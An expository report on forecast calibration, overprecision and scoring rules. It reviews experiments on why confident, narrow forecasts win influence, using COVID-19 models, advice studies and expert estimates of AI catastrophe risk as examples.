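# Why precise but miscalibrated risk models win influence, and what this means for AI risk estimates

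## Precision, calibration and how a forecast is scored

A risk model is a method, usually mathematical, for estimating how likely some harm is or how large it will be. Epidemiologists use such models to forecast deaths, climate economists use them to estimate the damage from warming, and some researchers now publish probabilities that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. The result is often a single figure or a narrow range, which officials can plan around but which may be unreliable. Speakers at a White House briefing on 31 March 2020 mentioned forecasts of COVID-19 deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle. IHME's 95% ranges should have missed the next day's death count in about 5% of US states. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) found that they missed in 51% to 76%.

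A forecast can be exact and influential even when its stated reliability is far too high. One hypothesis is that exactness itself makes forecasts influential, so models that overstate their precision displace those with more realistic estimates of their uncertainty. Testing this requires distinguishing between terms that people often use interchangeably.

### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Suppose a weather forecaster announces a 20% chance of rain on a hundred different days. She is calibrated at that level if it rains on about twenty of them, but not if it rains on fifty. A single day can't show whether she is calibrated, because a 20% forecast is compatible with both rain and sunshine. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) gives the general condition that events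 with a declared probability p should occur with relative frequency p.

For quantities such as deaths or prices, forecasters usually give a prediction interval, a range that should contain the future outcome with a stated probability, such as 95%. Researchers check these intervals by measuring coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside them. A calibrated forecaster's 95% intervals cover about 95% of outcomes, and her 50% intervals cover about half. Coverage can be measured over time or across places. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater signals, computes the share of locations whose interval contained the true value on a given date. But forecasts for different locations can miss for the same reason. If a public holiday delays death reports everywhere, fifty states may fall outside their intervals at once, and those fifty misses are little more evidence of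 poor calibration than a single miss.

Sharpness is how narrow a forecast is, whether or not it is right. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, point out that calibration is a joint property of the forecasts and the events that follow, whereas sharpness is a property of the forecasts only. This gives sharp forecasts an early advantage, because readers can see how narrow a range is as soon as it is published but can't check its calibration until outcomes are known, which may be long after the decision has been made.

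Accuracy, in the everyday sense of how close the best guess came, is different from both precision and calibration. Take three forecasts of next week's flu admissions at a hospital. One forecaster says 40 to 200, and 100 patients arrive. The range was right but too wide to be of much use to the hospital. Another says 90 to 110, and 150 arrive, so the range was narrow and wrong. A third warns that admissions "could rise sharply". That warning may be wise, and may even save lives, but nobody can score it because no number of patients would prove it wrong. People who speak this way never acquire a bad record, so miscalibration shows up only among those who give numbers.

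Calibration alone does not show that a forecast is good. Gneiting and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. Each round generates a state, comparable to the current condition of the atmosphere, and then an outcome scattered around that state. An ideal forecaster sees the state and gives the correct distribution around it. A "climatological" forecaster ignores the state and issues the same long-run distribution every time. The climatological forecaster's intervals have the right coverage, but they are about 40% wider than the ideal forecaster's because they must cover variation in the state as well as the scatter around it. A standard check records where each outcome fell within the forecast distribution and tests whether those positions are evenly spread. Both forecasters passed, and so did two others whom the researchers had deliberately given flawed forecasts. Gneiting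 and colleagues therefore define the aim of forecasting as "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration", which means making the distributions as narrow as possible while keeping them calibrated.

### Overprecision, and how to measure it

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) divides overconfidence into three faults: overestimation (believing one did better than one did), overplacement (believing one did better than others when one did not) and overprecision (being surer of an answer than the evidence allows). In the usual test of overprecision, people estimate a quantity such as the length of the Nile and give a range that they are 90% sure contains it. These ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

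Overprecise estimates can be too high or too low. In an example from Moore and Healy, a hundred students are all at least 90% sure that they scored below five on a ten-question quiz, but twenty of them scored above five. The students are pessimistic about their results and still too sure of them. Similarly, a risk estimate can be overprecise because the danger turns out to be far larger or far smaller than the range allowed.

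*Forecast Intervals for Infectious Disease Models* (Picard and Osthus, 2022) uses an overconfidence factor, which is the actual miss rate divided by the stated miss rate. If 95% intervals cover only 85% of outcomes, the factor is 15% / 5% = 3. A calibrated forecaster scores about 1. In the Nile experiments, the stated miss rate was 10% and the actual rate was over 50%, so the factor was above 5.

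Picard and Osthus applied the measure to 20 models that issued weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths for US states between June 2020 and March 2021. Each result rests on roughly 2,000 forecasts, and factors between 3 and 10 were typical. They also compared the average width of each model's 95% intervals with the average size of its errors and found no apparent relation. Among these models, a reader would have gained nothing by trusting the narrower interval. The comparison covers only one disease and one-week forecasts, so it cannot show that narrow intervals are uninformative in general. But it undermines the easiest defence of preferring sharp forecasts, which is that better modellers produce them.

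The same forecasters can be calibrated on one kind of question and overprecise on another. In a 2024 post on Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, economists compared professional forecasters' stated uncertainty with their actual errors. In data from 1982 to 2022, the two matched on average for horizons up to a year, but the forecasters were overconfident at longer horizons, according to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024). A good record of forecasting the next quarter is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is calibrated about the next decade.

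False precision is a different fault, in which a figure is stated more exactly than its method can support. The medical columnist Kevin Powell complains about articles reporting that 14.6% of respondents agreed and 79.2% strongly agreed, when the figures represent 7 and 38 people out of 48. One person would change the percentage by two points, so the digit after the decimal point carries no information about anyone beyond those 48. False precision and overprecision can occur separately. A forecast of "between 41.7 and 203.2 admissions" has unnecessary decimals but may be perfectly calibrated. Forecasts in round numbers, such as "about 100, give or take ten", may still be too narrow and miss most of the time.

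Whether an exact-looking probability is falsely precise depends on what the speaker means by it. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, considers someone who says there is a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan this year. Listeners may think the guess is accurate to the nearest percent. Rounding to 10%, or saying "pretty unlikely", avoids that impression but discards part of what the speaker believes, and a listener cannot tell a rounded 10% from one the speaker meant exactly. A figure given without a range also has no coverage to check. Manski (2020), in *The lure of incredible certitude*, describes such point predictions as common practice among economists and other researchers. A study's headline figure, the number it becomes known by, often has no range attached even when the study itself gives one.

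### Scoring an interval

Counting misses has two weaknesses as a way to grade forecasters. A miss by one patient counts the same as a miss by a thousand, and a forecaster can avoid misses altogether with absurdly wide ranges. A scoring rule, a formula that grades a forecast against the outcome, can take account of both problems. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the interval score, which for a 95% interval is

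**score = width of the interval + 40 × distance by which the outcome fell outside it**

The distance is zero when the outcome falls inside the interval, and lower scores are better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work follows this convention, while an influential older paper treats higher scores as better. The multiplier of 40 is 2 divided by the promised miss rate, 0.05. For an 80% interval it would be only 10, because the penalty for missing is smaller when the forecaster promises less coverage.

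Let forecaster A give 90 to 110 for the hospital admissions and forecaster B give 40 to 200, both as 95% intervals.

| Outcome | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 160 |
| 115 | 20 + 40 × 5 = 220 | 160 |
| 150 | 20 + 40 × 40 = 1,620 | 160 |
| 210 | 20 + 40 × 100 = 4,020 | 160 + 40 × 10 = 560 |

The multiplier makes the rule proper, which means that a forecaster does best on average by reporting what she believes. Suppose A considers raising the top of her range by one patient. She loses one point for the extra width whatever the outcome, but avoids losing 40 points if the outcome lies above the new limit. The change therefore improves her expected score if she thinks the chance of that is greater than 1 in 40, or 2.5%. She should stop where she thinks there is a 2.5% chance that the outcome lies above the range and, by the same reasoning, a 2.5% chance that it lies below,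 which makes the range an honest 95% interval.

Even with a proper rule, it takes many forecasts to identify an overprecise forecaster. Suppose that every miss by A is as large as the one at 150, adding 1,600 points to her score, and that B never misses. A's average score is then 20 plus 1,600 times her miss rate, while B's is 160. A scores better than B until she misses 8.75% of the time, nearly twice the promised rate.

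Now suppose A's true miss rate is 15%, an overconfidence factor of 3. In the long run she averages 260 points and clearly loses to B. Over five independent forecasts, though, she has a 44% chance of no misses, and with a clean record she looks eight times better than B. Her chance of still leading is about 20% after ten forecasts, about 18% after twenty and roughly 3% after a hundred. A short record can therefore make a narrow forecaster look better than she is, and for rare events there may be no record.

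The score does not replace a check of coverage. If A's misses were all smaller than 3.5 patients, she would beat B even if she missed every time, because a range that is slightly off can be more useful than an enormous one. B is not calibrated either, because a 95% interval that never misses is too wide. A third forecaster who shortened B's intervals until about one outcome in twenty fell outside would beat him.

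Epidemic forecasters mostly use an extension, the weighted interval score, which combines the error of the median forecast with the interval scores at several levels. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects forecasts from many groups in the United States, uses eleven levels. *EpiFlow* describes the score as the "de facto standard". Other proper rules can rank the same forecasts differently, for instance when the outcome surprises everybody. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31 with a sharper one that has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27, for an outcome of 190. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, favours the first, while the weighted interval score favours the second, whose range came closer to 190.

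An improper rule can do more harm, because it may reward overprecision outright. Until the 2018/2019 edition of FluSight, the flu forecasting contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the organisers used a variant of the logarithmic score that also gave credit for probability placed on values near the outcome, because they wanted to measure accuracy of practical significance. Suppose such a rule counts probability on neighbouring values in full, and a forecaster believes that 9, 10 and 11 are equally likely. If she reports this belief and the outcome is 9, she gets credit for the probability she placed on 9 and 10, which is two thirds of the total. If she overstates her certainty by putting everything on 10, she gets full credit whichever of the three occurs.

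### Three things an interval may describe

Two 95% intervals can describe different kinds of uncertainty. Some describe chance variation, the scatter in outcomes that remains even when the forecaster has the right model. Others include uncertainty about the model's form and inputs. Still others describe sampling error in an average of opinions, which is how much the average might have changed if the researchers had asked other people.

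Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, studied how people account for both chance and their own ignorance when they estimate a distribution. One question was how long a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia takes to commute. A good answer should be more spread out than the true distribution in the census data, because it has to allow for error in one's beliefs about Philadelphia as well as differences between commuters. In three experiments, people's answers were about as spread out as the real distributions, and therefore too narrow. The participants knew that their knowledge was limited but did not know how to widen their answers to reflect this.

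Professional modellers face a similar problem, because an interval computed from one model leaves out the chance that another reasonable model would have given a different answer. This omitted uncertainty can be large. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), researchers given the same data and hypothesis produced 1,253 distinct models. Many of the choices that distinguished these models were so small that the researchers did not notice making them, and greater expertise did not reduce the variation.

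An interval around an average can be very narrow even when individual outcomes vary widely. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman illustrate this in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (2020) with an invented sport in which players slide boulders over ice. Individual slides mostly run between 70 and 130 metres, but after 1,000 slides the average is known to within about one metre. More slides would narrow the interval around the average but not the range of individual slides, which is what a player needs to predict her next slide. Specialists also confuse the two. In experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty, Zhang, Heck and colleagues found in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (2023) that people who saw only the uncertainty about an average could significantly overestimate the effect of a treatment.

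Averages of expert opinion bring this problem into AI risk estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts using a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. One question was how likely dangerous AI capabilities were to cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The average answer was 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. Surveying four times as many similar experts would have made the interval about half as wide without adding any new knowledge about AI.

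Nobody can check such an interval for coverage as they could a forecast of deaths, because the catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and neither outcome is a number that could fall between 16.9 and 26.4. Saeri and colleagues say in a footnote that their values "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A reader who misses the footnote could easily mistake the interval for the margin of error on the actual risk.

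### What counts as influence

Here, a figure has influence if people cite it, official bodies adopt it in their own work, or it changes a decision. Citations are easy to count, and adoption shows up in regulations, budgets and official scenarios. A changed decision is much harder to establish, because it takes evidence of what officials would have done without the figure. Marchant and colleagues write that the IHME forecasts influenced policy makers at the highest levels of the US government, but their evidence is that the forecasts came up at White House press conferences, which shows only that they were cited. Officials may cite a figure after they have made up their minds, and the citation would look the same as if the figure had changed the decision.

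## How people respond to confident and precise advice

Experiments can isolate the effect of confidence better than records of who cited a figure, because researchers can give two groups the same advice and change only how sure the adviser seems. These experiments have produced conflicting results, and *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) describes two competing hypotheses to explain them.

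According to the confidence heuristic, listeners take confidence as a sign of knowledge, so a surer adviser has more influence whether or not she deserves it. According to the calibration hypothesis, listeners compare confidence with results when they can, so an adviser who was wrong should lose more credibility if she was sure than if she was hesitant. The two predictions differ only once listeners can see an adviser's errors. If listeners know nothing about her record, both hypotheses predict that they will favour the surer adviser, because people may presume that she has good reason to be sure.

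An adviser can seem confident by speaking firmly, stating a probability close to 100% or giving a narrow range. Researchers can compare probabilities and ranges with outcomes to see whether they were too precise, but they can't do this with tone of voice. A finding about one of these ways of seeming confident may not hold for the others.

### A narrow range that misses

The clearest evidence that people prefer narrow ranges comes from Yaniv and Foster's *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), in which participants ranked estimates by preference. Their later paper, *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), describes one item from that study, about how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Respondents saw two estimates, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300, and learned the correct answer, 159, before saying which estimate was better. Ninety percent chose 140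 to 150, although only the wide range contained the answer.

This choice is easier to defend than it looks. The midpoint of the narrow range was off by 14 countries and the midpoint of the wide range by 16, so they were about equally good as best guesses. Under the interval score, where lower is better, the result depends on the confidence level assigned to the ranges. If they are 95% intervals, the narrow range scores 10 + 40 × 9 = 370 and the wide one scores 250, so the wide one is better. If they are 90% intervals, the multiplier falls from 40 to 20 and the narrow range is better, with a score of 190. The estimates came without any stated probability, and a respondent who read them as ordinary guesses had good reason to prefer the range of 140 to 150.

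Yaniv and Foster explain such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. To measure error, they divide the distance between a range's midpoint and the truth by the range's width. For 140 to 150, when the truth is 159, the result is 14 / 10 = 1.4. Two other estimates, 120 to 140 and 130 to 132, have midpoints almost equally far from 159, but their ratios are about 1.5 and 14. On this account, listeners like a narrow range only if this ratio is modest. *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (1990) reports an earlier version of the task, in which participants imagined being a senator who compares two aides' estimates with the truth and decides which aide to consult in future. The trade-off model predicted their preferences too.

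Everyday experience may teach people to trust narrow ranges. In the 1997 paper, three groups of 43 or 44 people each answered 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges. Only about half of the ranges contained the answer, even in the group asked for 95% intervals. But a person's wider ranges usually came with larger errors, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82. That relation may partly reflect the questions' different units, since they covered both dates and the heights of mountains. Still, a narrow range from an acquaintance suggests a small error. Picard and Osthus found no such relation when they compared COVID-19 models, so trusting narrow ranges could mislead an official who is choosing between models, even though it works in conversation.

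### An overconfident adviser with an equal record

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who gave probabilities that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. A news release from Wake Forest University, where Stone taught, adds that the advisers judged 24 stocks and got the same number right. Two thirds of the students preferred to hire the overconfident adviser. Her confidence also affected how many correct calls they believed she had made.

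An overconfident adviser could look better than a moderate one who is right equally often. Suppose that each is right about 18 of the 24 stocks, and that the moderate adviser always gives her prediction a 75% chance while the overconfident one always says 95%. A student who compares them stock by stock will find the overconfident adviser closer to the truth 18 times and further from it six times. But the moderate adviser does better on the quadratic score, a proper scoring rule that squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. She averages 0.19 and the overconfident adviser 0.23, with lower scores better, because each of the six confident errors scores 0.90. Without a scoring rule, a student would have to tally the results and compare 95% with the actual success rate of 75% to notice this.

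### When listeners can see the errors

Errors are easier to notice when they are few and obvious. In a study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007), people read hypothetical eyewitness testimony from a trial. *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022) reports that readers found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one when her testimony was correct or they didn't know whether it was. Once she turned out to be wrong, they found her less credible than a hesitant witness who was also wrong.

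Sah and colleagues looked for the same pattern when participants could earn prizes for accuracy. In their first experiment, 184 people, over 90% of them students, estimated strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. After each participant made a first estimate, an adviser gave a ten-pound range and a percentage confidence in it, and the participant could then revise the estimate. Stated confidence averaged 95% for sure advisers and 30% for unsure ones. Each participant had one adviser, who was either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs. Participants saw the true weight after each of these photographs.

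Credibility ratings followed the calibration hypothesis. Among advisers who had been right, participants gave the sure one an average rating of 4.00 and the unsure one 3.67. Among those who had been wrong, the sure adviser got only 2.23, against 2.84 for the unsure one. Sah and colleagues also measured persuasion, as how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the advice. People moved 84% of the way towards accurate advisers and 54% of the way towards inaccurate ones. The adviser's confidence made no significant difference to persuasion, even though overconfidence had damaged credibility. Stanciu and Fiser suggest this was because the advisers were always right or always wrong, so participants had nothing to gain by attending to confidence as well as accuracy.

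The second experiment, with 377 participants from a similar pool, varied access to feedback. Some participants learned for free how accurate their adviser had been, some never found out, and others could buy the information for one lottery ticket per photograph. A perfect estimate earned only two tickets.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Persuasion by sure advisers | Persuasion by unsure advisers | Significant difference? |
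|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | No |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | Yes |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | Yes |

Without feedback, participants also rated confident advisers as more credible than less confident ones (3.54 versus 3.20). They could not tell which advisers were accurate and could judge them only by their confidence.

When feedback was for sale, 44% of participants bought it at least once. Out of five opportunities, participants with a confident adviser bought it 0.63 times on average, and those with an unsure adviser bought it 1.58 times. Sah and colleagues assigned advisers at random, so this difference is good evidence that confidence discouraged checking. Overconfidence may therefore help a forecaster both by making listeners follow her more closely and by making them less likely to look at her record. Among participants who bought no feedback, confident advisers were about twice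 as persuasive as unsure ones (0.83 against 0.42). There was no difference among buyers, but participants chose whether to buy, so the buyers may have been less impressed by confidence to begin with.

Even people who know an adviser's record may not use it well. Stanciu and Fiser illustrate how people should adjust an adviser's stated confidence, using the example of two students, Anna and Emma. Both scored 70% on their last maths test, but Anna had expected 100% and Emma 60%. Now Anna is 90% confident that she can solve an equation, and Emma is 70% confident. After allowing for their past errors, Anna's chance is about 60% and Emma's is about 80%, so it is better to ask Emma.

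Stanciu and Fiser tested whether people reason this way with 60 participants recruited online. Each participant watched two fictional players perform a simple visual task for 120 rounds and saw the players' confidence and the right answers. The participant then placed 60 bets using only the players' conflicting answers. The example requires people to correct the stated confidence from one bet to the next, and participants did not do this. Calibration still had some effect, since more confident players had more influence only when they were also calibrated. With so few participants, the experiment is weak evidence about the size of that effect.

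### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

An adviser who says "I am not sure" admits ignorance, whereas one who gives a 57% chance may know everything there is to know about an unpredictable event. Gaertig and Simmons separated these cases in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, reported in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). In most of the studies, people predicted the results of basketball or baseball games using good advice that the researchers had based on betting markets. Some advisers said flatly that a team would win. Others began with "I am not sure", or gave a probability or a range of scores, such as 197 to 217 points. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives these examples.

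Participants thought less of advisers who said they were not sure, but they did not rate advice lower for containing a range or a probability. The blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022) quotes the results. Participants rated advice such as "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" above a flat prediction that the Cubs would win. In another study, they chose between two advisers. When the first gave a flat prediction and the second gave an approximate chance, 82.4% chose the second. Only 16.2% chose the second when the advisers swapped styles. However, the word "probably" lowered ratings.

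These results can be reconciled with Price and Stone's because the researchers offered people different choices. Both of Price and Stone's advisers gave probabilities, and the students preferred the adviser whose probabilities were more extreme. Gaertig and Simmons mostly compared a probability with a flat prediction, and a flat prediction about a baseball game is hard to believe. They also found that people liked uncertain advice better when the stated probability was larger. A listener could consistently think that a 90% chance sounds more expert than a 60% chance, and that both sound more expert than a guarantee.

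The 2018 studies are strong evidence that advisers do not need to feign certainty, but much weaker evidence against the appeal of exact figures, because participants preferred "a 57% chance" to the less exact "probably".

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) then tested whether people act on uncertain advice, in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. Participants made a prediction and then saw an adviser's or a statistical model's best guess, either alone or with an interval around it. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of those. The effect was small, about three percentage points in the sports studies.

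In a study close to this report's subject, Gaertig and Simmons asked 3,622 people on 10 July 2020 to predict how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 by 1 August. Each participant saw a forecast from one of 16 real models, and half of them also saw its 95% interval. One forecast was 146,000 deaths, with an interval from 140,000 to 158,000. Participants moved their predictions 52% of the way towards forecasts with intervals and 48% towards those without.

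Another study compared 75% intervals with wider 95% intervals around the same best guess. People chose the adviser's guess over their own 34.8% of the time when it had no interval, 40.6% with the narrower interval and 40.8% with the wider one. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that listeners mainly value signs that an adviser has thought about uncertainty. If so, an honest forecaster loses little influence by giving a range of reasonable width, but an overprecise forecaster may get the same credit for a range that is much too narrow. None of the 12 studies tested this, because the intervals came from past data, betting odds or published models, and no adviser deliberately gave a narrow range with an inflated probability.

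An exploratory analysis of the COVID-19 study suggests that narrow intervals have another advantage. Seeing the model's interval increased movement towards the forecast from 49% to 56% among participants whose first guess lay outside it, but reduced movement from 43% to 37% among those whose guess lay inside, presumably because it reassured them that their guess was reasonable. A narrower interval leaves more people's guesses outside it, so if the pattern holds for overprecise intervals, a modeller who understates the uncertainty would persuade more people that their guesses are unreasonable.

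### Ranges and verbal hedges

Forecasters may still fear that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, some participants read that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also read either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

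Across the four experiments, numeric ranges lowered trust in the numbers by 0.15 standard deviations, and explicit verbal statements of uncertainty lowered it by 0.55. Ranges lowered trust in the source by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, and verbal statements lowered it by 0.21. The researchers then varied a live BBC News article about unemployment and surveyed 1,531 readers. Those who saw a rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% recognised that the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much as other readers did. A follow-up paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also found that unquantified statements of uncertainty reduced trust in the information more than ranges did.

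Participants had reason to react more strongly to the phrase "somewhat higher or lower", which left them to imagine the size of the error, and they did judge the figures to be more uncertain after reading it. In the third experiment, van der Bles and colleagues told participants that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding a range from 17,000 to 215,000 did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but giving the same range without the central figure did. Doubling the width of a range in another experiment had little effect, perhaps because participants did not know what a normal margin of error would be.

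Some people take a range as a bad sign. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research on environmental health risks in which 8% to 20% of participants saw ranges as signs of dishonesty and incompetence, while 25% to 49% saw them as signs of honesty and competence. People may also respond differently to uncertainty in forecasts than in unemployment statistics. Those statistics describe the recent past, which readers may expect a statistics office to know, whereas people generally expect some uncertainty about the future.

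Listeners also differ in how they interpret high confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) measured how readily people question their first thoughts, using the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems with tempting wrong answers. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective people tended to see it as a sign of incompetence and rated moderately confident advisers as more expert, unless the situation seemed highly certain. The pattern appeared in judgements about financial advice, product performance and sports. Advisers could also seem more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next, even if this lowered their average confidence.

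Price and Stone found hints that people with a higher need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking, preferred the overconfident adviser more strongly. Enjoying thinking is different from questioning one's intuitions, and perhaps only the latter protects against overconfident advice.

### Students, online volunteers and officials

None of these experiments tested how officials or journalists respond to advice. Price and Stone's participants were college students, as were most of Sah's. Gaertig and Simmons relied largely on Americans recruited through online platforms. They consider this sample more representative than students, but not representative of people in other countries. BBC readers are closer to the audience for real risk estimates, but they had no decision to make.

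The results on feedback probably apply to officials in one respect, since nobody can punish an error they don't know about. How strongly officials respond to confidence is much less certain. They have staff who can check a forecaster's record, they may deal with the same modellers for years, and the stakes are far higher than a lottery ticket. If they are also more reflective than the average volunteer, Palmeira and Heath's results suggest that extreme confidence might put them off. But experiments by Zhang and colleagues with medical professionals and data scientists showed that training does not reliably prevent people from misreading uncertainty.

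Officials also have to justify their choices to other people, which the experiments leave out. The blogger who wrote about Gaertig and Simmons produces population projections for local councils. He reports that planners know the projections are uncertain but usually want a single total for each year, partly because uncertainty is hard to explain to elected decision-makers. An official could therefore prefer an exact figure without believing it any more than a range.

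Journalists affect which advice becomes influential mainly by choosing what to report. Van der Bles and colleagues cite earlier research in which journalists found scientific uncertainty hard to communicate and regularly left it out. Even readers who would trust a range can't respond to it if the reporter omits it.

### Why delayed outcomes favour overprecision

Narrow ranges win credit before anyone knows the outcome, and Yaniv and Foster thought this might push people towards estimates that are too narrow. In Sah's experiments, confidence increased both credibility and persuasion when there was no feedback on advisers' accuracy. When feedback was free, confidence did not significantly increase persuasion, and it made inaccurate advisers less credible.

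Together, these results predict that overprecision should win the most influence where outcomes arrive late or never. A modeller whose range for tomorrow's deaths is too narrow can lose credibility within days if somebody compares the forecasts with the counts. Estimating economic damage in 2100 carries almost no such risk. Neither does estimating the probability of human extinction, since survival is compatible with any figure below 100%. Many real forecasts have public outcomes, but checking them takes work, much as Sah's participants had to buy feedback, and people may be least inclined to check the forecasters who seem most certain.

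The prediction would be wrong if overprecise forecasters kept their influence after quick and obvious misses, or if honest ranges for distant outcomes were as influential as narrow ones. The second is a serious possibility, because participants in Gaertig and Simmons's studies followed advice slightly more when it included an interval, even though they received no feedback on their forecasts during the studies. A direct test would give listeners the same best guess with either an honest 95% interval or a much narrower one also labeled 95%, and withhold the outcome.

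## How competition and official demand favour narrow forecasts

Experimental volunteers may prefer narrow ranges, but this does not explain which models governments adopt. That takes an argument about forecasters and officials too, and it has three premises:

1. Users favour precise forecasts.
2. Users must act before they can check whether the forecasts are calibrated.
3. Forecasters gain when people use their work, so they narrow their ranges to attract users, or the cautious ones lose users and drop out.

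The argument that influence goes to overprecise forecasters also assumes that a narrow range is weak evidence of a small error. If the forecasters who knew most gave the narrowest ranges, users who picked them would be choosing well. Picard and Osthus found that the assumption held among 20 COVID-19 models, but it may not hold elsewhere.

### What users want and what they can check

The experiments on advice only partly support the claim that users favour precision. In some, people preferred narrow ranges and overconfident advisers, but in others, advisers lost no influence by adding an honest interval to their best guess.

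Users cannot check a forecast in advance, but they can look at the forecaster's earlier work if there is any. Even a public record may not count for much, though. According to an article in The New Yorker, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found in 2005 that the pundits who gave the most interesting interviews got more press coverage, and that being interesting was only weakly correlated with being accurate. The article gives the example of the commentator Pat Buchanan, who predicted in July 2012 that Syria's president would "be gone" by early September. He was wrong, but television programmes kept inviting him. A health ministry choosing a model has more reason to care about errors than a television producer looking for lively guests.

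### Advisers who compete for customers

The best evidence that competition makes forecasters overprecise comes from Radzevick and Moore's *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), which describes experiments where advisers tried to sell their advice. In one, several advisers competed for customers. In another, each adviser had a single customer, who could not go elsewhere. Advisers were overconfident in both, and overconfidence helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they competed. Competition had the same effect in a third experiment, where some advisers were better than others.

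A press report quoted in Isegoria's *People prefer confidence to expertise* (2009) describes an experimental market for advice. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. They could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser had chosen. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and the advisers' answers became more precise as the game went on. This trend disappeared when guessers no longer chose between advisers and only decided whether to buy advice.

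The same press report, quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, adds that people were willing to forgive a confident adviser's poor track record. But these buyers had to choose an adviser before seeing the advice. Officials can usually see the forecasts, and often the methods, before they choose a model, so they can judge by more than confidence and past results.

Radzevick and Moore blame the customers, who reward confidence and do too little to penalise errors. If they are right, advisers should become more cautious once customers start punishing overconfidence. Van Zant (2021) tested this in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*. Over ten rounds, 216 people recruited online predicted whether stocks would reach a reference price. Some kept their predictions private. Others acted as advisers and earned a raffle ticket whenever a client paid to see their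 prediction.

The client was an algorithm that Van Zant based on the choices of 101 earlier participants. In the first round, each extra percentage point of confidence raised an adviser's odds of being hired by 5%. After that, each extra point lowered the odds by 5% if the adviser's last prediction had been wrong, and made no difference if it had been right. Caution was therefore the better policy, but advisers did not adopt it. Participants were 81% confident on average and right 53% of the time, and the advisers were more overconfident than the people who answered in private. The gap was still there in the tenth round.

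Other experiments in the paper suggest that advisers exaggerate knowingly. In one, 220 people stated their confidence first as advisers and then in private, where honest answers improved their chance of a prize. Those who had earned raffle tickets for being hired were more confident as advisers than in private, but those without this incentive were not. Van Zant also surveyed 94 professional advisers in fields such as law, finance and consulting. When asked about a time when their business or career depended on seeming expert, 37% admitted conveying more confidence than they knew was justified, compared with 16% when asked about a time when nothing depended on it.

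These results support the claim that forecasters gain from seeming sure, but they change the account of how overprecision spreads. Van Zant's advisers exaggerated their certainty from the beginning, rather than learning to do so from the market, and continued even when they lost customers as a result. Publishing forecasters' records may therefore do more to help users choose than to make forecasters careful. However, the advisers had only ten rounds of noisy feedback, and Van Zant allows that advisers might learn from clearer or more frequent penalties.

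Competition also seems to add fairly little to the overconfidence people already have. In the experiment closest to risk modelling, 360 participants gave 90% ranges for the weights of people in photographs. The ranges contained the true weight only 61% of the time, which is an overconfidence factor of 3.9. Participants who could earn more by seeming expert gave narrower ranges to an audience than in private, but the difference was only 0.15 standard deviations. A trading experiment, *Overconfidence and Market Performance*, found no systematic effect of market exposure on traders' overconfidence. Traders make money by being right and have no client to impress, so the two results are compatible.

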